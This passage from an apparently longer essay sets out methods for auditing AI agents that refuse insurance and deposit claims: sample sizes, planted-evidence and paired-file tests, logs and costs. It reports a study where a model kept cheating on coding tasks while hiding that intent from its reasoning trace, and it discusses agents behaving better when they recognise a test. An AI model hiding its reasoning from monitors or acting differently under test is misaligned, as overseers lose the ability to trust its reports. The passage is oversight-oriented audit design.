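For a rate of 5%, this takes 59 files, because 0.95^59 is about 0.049. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor notices only half of them, the chance that a file appears clean rises to 1 − *p*/2, and the sample has to be about twice as large:

| Breach rate to rule out | Clean files needed if the auditor notices every breach | Clean files needed if the auditor notices half |
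|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 85 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for failures to investigate. To find them reliably, the auditor has to reinvestigate each sampled claim, for example by calling the surgeon the agent did not call.

A random sample can also miss a fault that affects every claim in a small group. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 10,000 refusals involve attachments longer than 100 pages, and the agent misreads all of them. A random sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including none of the 200. An auditor who suspects a problem with long attachments should draw a separate sample from those claims, because the first file would reveal it. The NAIC handbook calls this stratified sampling and requires examiners to weight the groups before they estimate an overall rate. In the State Farm examination, a smoke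 claim was nearly twice as likely to enter the sample as a closed claim, so the 52% figure can't be applied to all the company's fire claims without weighting.

A sample supports conclusions only about the group it came from. The handbook gives the example of an insurer whose Chicago office's files are no guide to its Philadelphia office. An AI agent with a new model or new instructions may differ from the earlier version as much as one office differs from another. If one version breached its duties in 1% of refusals and its replacement in 15%, a sample split equally between them would suggest a rate of about 8%, which is wrong for both.

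The company should not choose the files. The handbook warns about a company's programmers reducing 500,000 policies to a list of 500, from which examiners draw 50. Even if the examiners draw at random, the list may leave out a whole region or every claim that closed without payment. An auditor of an AI agent should start with all the agent's adverse decisions, including reduced payments and claims that closed because the claimant stopped replying.

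### Why appeals are a poor guide

Companies and their critics often use successful appeals to estimate how many refusals are wrong. Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 claims, 20 people appeal, and the company reverses 18 of those refusals. The reversal rate is 90%, the same figure the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case use. But nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 refusals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (18 in 10,000), if all of them were right, to 99.98% (9,998 in 10,000), if all of them were wrong.

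Under the NAIC's handbook, if examiners find 10 violations in 20 files that they did not select at random, they can cite the insurer for 10 violations but can't conclude that half of all its files contain violations.

It is also hard to know whether appeals make the refusals look better or worse than they are. People with strong evidence have more reason to appeal, which would make the refusals look worse. But a claimant whose surgeon never heard from the agent may not know that the surgeon would have supported the claim, and so may accept the refusal. The worst failures to investigate could therefore be missing from the appeals. Some reversals also depend on new documents that the agent could not have obtained earlier, and these reversals don't show that the original refusal was careless.

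Complaints have the same weakness. In the State Farm examination, examiners alleged 10 violations in the 10 files with complaints to the company, or one per file, and 181 in the 70 open claims, or about 2.6 per file. Ten files are too few to prove much, but the comparison doesn't suggest that complaints led examiners to the worst cases.

A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. If an outside reviewer reinvestigates 300 of 10,000 refusals and finds that 24 were wrong, the error rate is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. Appeals are still useful as leads, since several successful ones about the same kind of document are a good reason to sample more claims that include it.

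### Logs, stated reasons and reasoning traces

Of the three kinds of evidence an AI agent can leave about a decision, logs are the most reliable if the software around the model writes them automatically, because they don't depend on the model's own account. A log can list and time each page the agent opened, each search it ran and each message it sent. The order of these events can matter as much as the list of pages. If an agent drafts a refusal at 10:02:04 and first opens the surgeon's letter at 10:02:09, it did not base the draft on the letter.

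Shahid and colleagues propose a protocol that would make such records harder to alter. It uses an append-only log, where software can add entries but nobody can remove them. Each recorded change by a human reviewer also carries a content hash, a short code calculated from the text that no longer matches if anyone edits the text later. If evidence were hashed too, an examiner could confirm that the surgeon's letter in the file is the version the agent received. But the log would prove only that the agent opened the letter, not that it took the letter into account.

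An auditor can check the reasons in a refusal letter against the file, as the court did in *Wilson*. But a letter can correctly quote an exclusion and leave out the evidence that the exclusion does not apply, so the auditor has to read the rest of the file as well.

Reasoning traces can omit what influenced an agent's decision, even though they look like the best evidence of how it decided. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing the intention but often still cheated.

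That experiment shows that an auditor can't assume the trace is complete. It did not involve insurance claims, though, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often a claims agent's trace would be incomplete.

A trace is therefore better evidence against a company than for it. Regulators should take it seriously if an agent admits to ignoring a claim, but a trace that carefully weighs both sides is weak evidence that the agent's decision was fair. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that regulators should be careful about how they use traces. If they fined a company whenever a trace mentioned saving money, the company would have a reason to train its agent not to mention it, making the traces less informative. It would be safer for regulators to require companies to keep the traces, but base penalties on what the agent did.

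### Planted evidence

An auditor can test an agent without relying on its account by giving it a claim for which the right procedure is known and observing what it does. The proposed experiment, in which a surgeon's opinion is either in the file or can be obtained with one message, would work as such a test, showing whether an agent asks for missing evidence.

An auditor can test whether the agent searches as hard for evidence that helps the claimant as for evidence that damages the claimant's case. The auditor could prepare 100 claims with a helpful document in a place that a reasonable search would reach, such as an earlier repair invoice in the insurer's own archive, and another 100 with a damaging document in the same place. If the agent finds 95 of the damaging documents and only 60 of the helpful ones, it is not looking equally hard for both. Using the same places matters because otherwise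 the helpful documents might have been harder to find.

The sampling formula applies here too. If an agent finds all 59 helpful documents that the auditor planted, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of such documents in similar claims. That conclusion doesn't cover kinds of evidence the auditor did not think to plant. As in the surgeon experiment, the test set also needs some invalid claims.

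### Files that differ in one fact

An auditor can also give the agent two files that differ only in one fact that should change the decision. If a surgeon's letter attributes an injury to a crash in one file and to an old illness in the other, an agent that makes the same decision in both has probably ignored the letter.

Other facts, such as whether the claimant has mentioned a lawyer, should make no difference to what the company owes. AI agents sometimes give different answers to the same file, so a few mismatched pairs don't prove that such a fact affected the decision, but random variation should favour each version about equally often. Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs and gets different decisions in 30 of them. The agent paid only the claimant who mentioned a lawyer in 25 of those pairs, and only the other claimant in the remaining five. If mentioning a lawyer made no difference, a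 split at least that uneven would occur about once in 3,000 audits.

This method could have revealed a problem that is very hard to detect in ordinary files. An examiner who reads one claim sees a plausible offer to a claimant without a lawyer, but not what the agent would have offered the same person if they had a lawyer.

### Removing the company's stake

Equal consideration requires a company to judge the evidence without giving itself credit for keeping money it owes. An auditor can test this by changing who benefits from the decision. For example, the auditor could run an agent on 200 disputes over damage to rented camper vans, using two sets of instructions. In one set of runs, the agent has its normal instructions, and the rental firm keeps any deposit the agent withholds. In the other, the instructions state that an independent scheme holds the deposits and that the firm's income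 will be the same whatever the agent decides.

If the agent withholds 90 deposits under its normal instructions and 60 when the firm has no stake, the difference of 30 can't be due to the evidence, which is identical. The auditor should repeat the runs to rule out chance. The new instructions may also have changed more than the firm's stake. An agent told it works for an independent scheme might require stronger proof before it blames anyone, which is a different standard but not necessarily a fairer one. The auditor could try several wordings to see whether the gap persists.

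An agent can pass this test and still be careless. If it never retrieves the earlier photographs, no matter who benefits, it might withhold 90 deposits in both sets of runs. The planted-evidence test would detect that fault.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests are less useful if an agent behaves better when it recognises them. Models often recognise that Vending-Bench is a simulation, and an artificial claim file may be just as easy to identify. An auditor can make test claims more realistic by building them from real closed claims, with the names changed and later documents removed.

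Auditors can also use logs to compare the agent's behaviour in test and live claims. Suppose the agent contacts a doctor in 80% of test claims that lack a medical opinion, but in only 30% of the company's live claims with the same gap. The test result is then weak evidence of how the agent treats real claimants. The agent may have recognised the test, or the live system may give it less time or fewer tools. The auditor can reject the test result as evidence of compliance without knowing the reason for the difference.

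A regulator could also send test claims through the live system. This would give the most realistic results, but the regulator would need clear legal authority, because submitting an invented claim to an insurer is ordinarily fraud. The insurer would need a way to recover any payments, and any doctors or witnesses the agent contacts would have to be part of the test.

### Who would do it

Unlike most auditors, an insurance regulator can compel a company to cooperate and can choose what to examine. The NAIC's handbook has regulators tell an insurer in advance how they will bill it, so the insurer can pay for the examination without choosing the examiner. That separation is valuable because a company choosing its own auditor could pick one whose findings it can predict. The *Nicolau* case shows what can happen when a company chooses an expert that way.

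The handbook's usual notice period would need to change. Examiners normally give an insurer at least 60 days' notice, unless they fear that it will destroy records or that delay would harm policyholders. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon, so the auditor should test the version that made the sampled decisions. The company therefore has to keep its old settings and, if it can, access to the old model.

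Retailers and van rental firms have no equivalent of an insurance commissioner who routinely samples their files. Private auditors could fill part of the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers who cover losses from AI agents require regular performance tests, and that standards bodies accredit outside auditors. It also proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. It cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

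The precedent fits some risks better than others. A fire insurer loses money whenever faulty wiring burns down a building it covers, so it wants safe wiring. A rental firm's liability insurer, however, loses money only when a customer sues or threatens to. If almost nobody sues over a $2,400 deposit, that insurer has little reason to care how many deposits the agent wrongly keeps. Private insurance may therefore encourage audits for disasters and expensive lawsuits, but not for small, frequent refusals. A consumer protection agency or a legislature would have to require audits of those refusals.

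A company that uses an agent also needs help from its vendor. According to the NAIC's August minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best said that the rights to test a system and to be told of important updates depend on vendor contracts and can be hard to obtain. He also recommended deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new review. For a claims agent, these should include a new model, new instructions, a change in how much text it can read, and the loss of a tool it uses to request evidence.

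### Privilege and trade secrets

A company may hesitate to test its agent because a plaintiff could use the results as evidence of recklessness. It could have lawyers commission the test and then claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the claim files and the agent's logs should remain available to the plaintiff. Whether privilege covers the measured error rate could depend on who ordered the test and why.

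A legal duty to test would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid creating evidence by staying ignorant. A legislature might also exempt a company from punitive damages if it finds a fault, corrects it promptly and compensates the people affected. Those people could still recover their losses.

Trade secrets are easier to accommodate, since an auditor can run planted-evidence and paired-file tests on the working agent without seeing its source code or the model's internal parameters. The auditor should still see the company's instructions to the agent, because a payout target in them would be direct evidence of what the agent was told to do.

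Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* recommends that policyholders' lawyers seek the data used to train claims software, because evidence that the software was designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim. That makes sense for a program like Colossus, whose offers depend on the settlements used to tune it. For a general-purpose language model, the training data would probably reveal much less about a refusal than the instructions and the log.

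Confidentiality also limits what claimants can learn from regulators. According to the NAIC's February minutes, states in the AI pilot planned to use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential. California's examination of State Farm suggests a workable compromise. The law requires the department to publish the adopted report, including the number of alleged violations of each rule and the company's replies, but the public does not get the claim files.

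### What an audit would cost

Reinvestigating claims is the expensive part of an audit. Suppose it costs $150 a claim to reread the file, call a witness or doctor, and decide whether the refusal was right. Checking the 299 files needed to rule out a 1% breach rate would then cost $44,850. For an insurer that refuses 100,000 claims a year, that is about 45 cents per refusal.

A small company would pay more per refusal. A retailer with 500 refusals a year would need 225 clean files to reach the same conclusion, even after adjusting for the smaller total. That would cost $33,750, or $67.50 per refusal, which is most of the price of the broken kettle. A more sensible approach would be to aim for a 5% limit, or to sample over several years if the agent stayed the same.

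Behavioural tests are cheaper to repeat. Someone has to write the test claims and confirm the right answers, but the same set can then serve many companies. If 400 runs cost $2 each in computing, a retest after a change of model costs $800. Developers could pay for the main set of tests and share the results with everyone who uses the agent. Each company would then need a smaller test with its own instructions, limits and tools. The auditor would have to keep the test claims secret and replace them regularly, since an agent trained on them might pass without becoming more careful.
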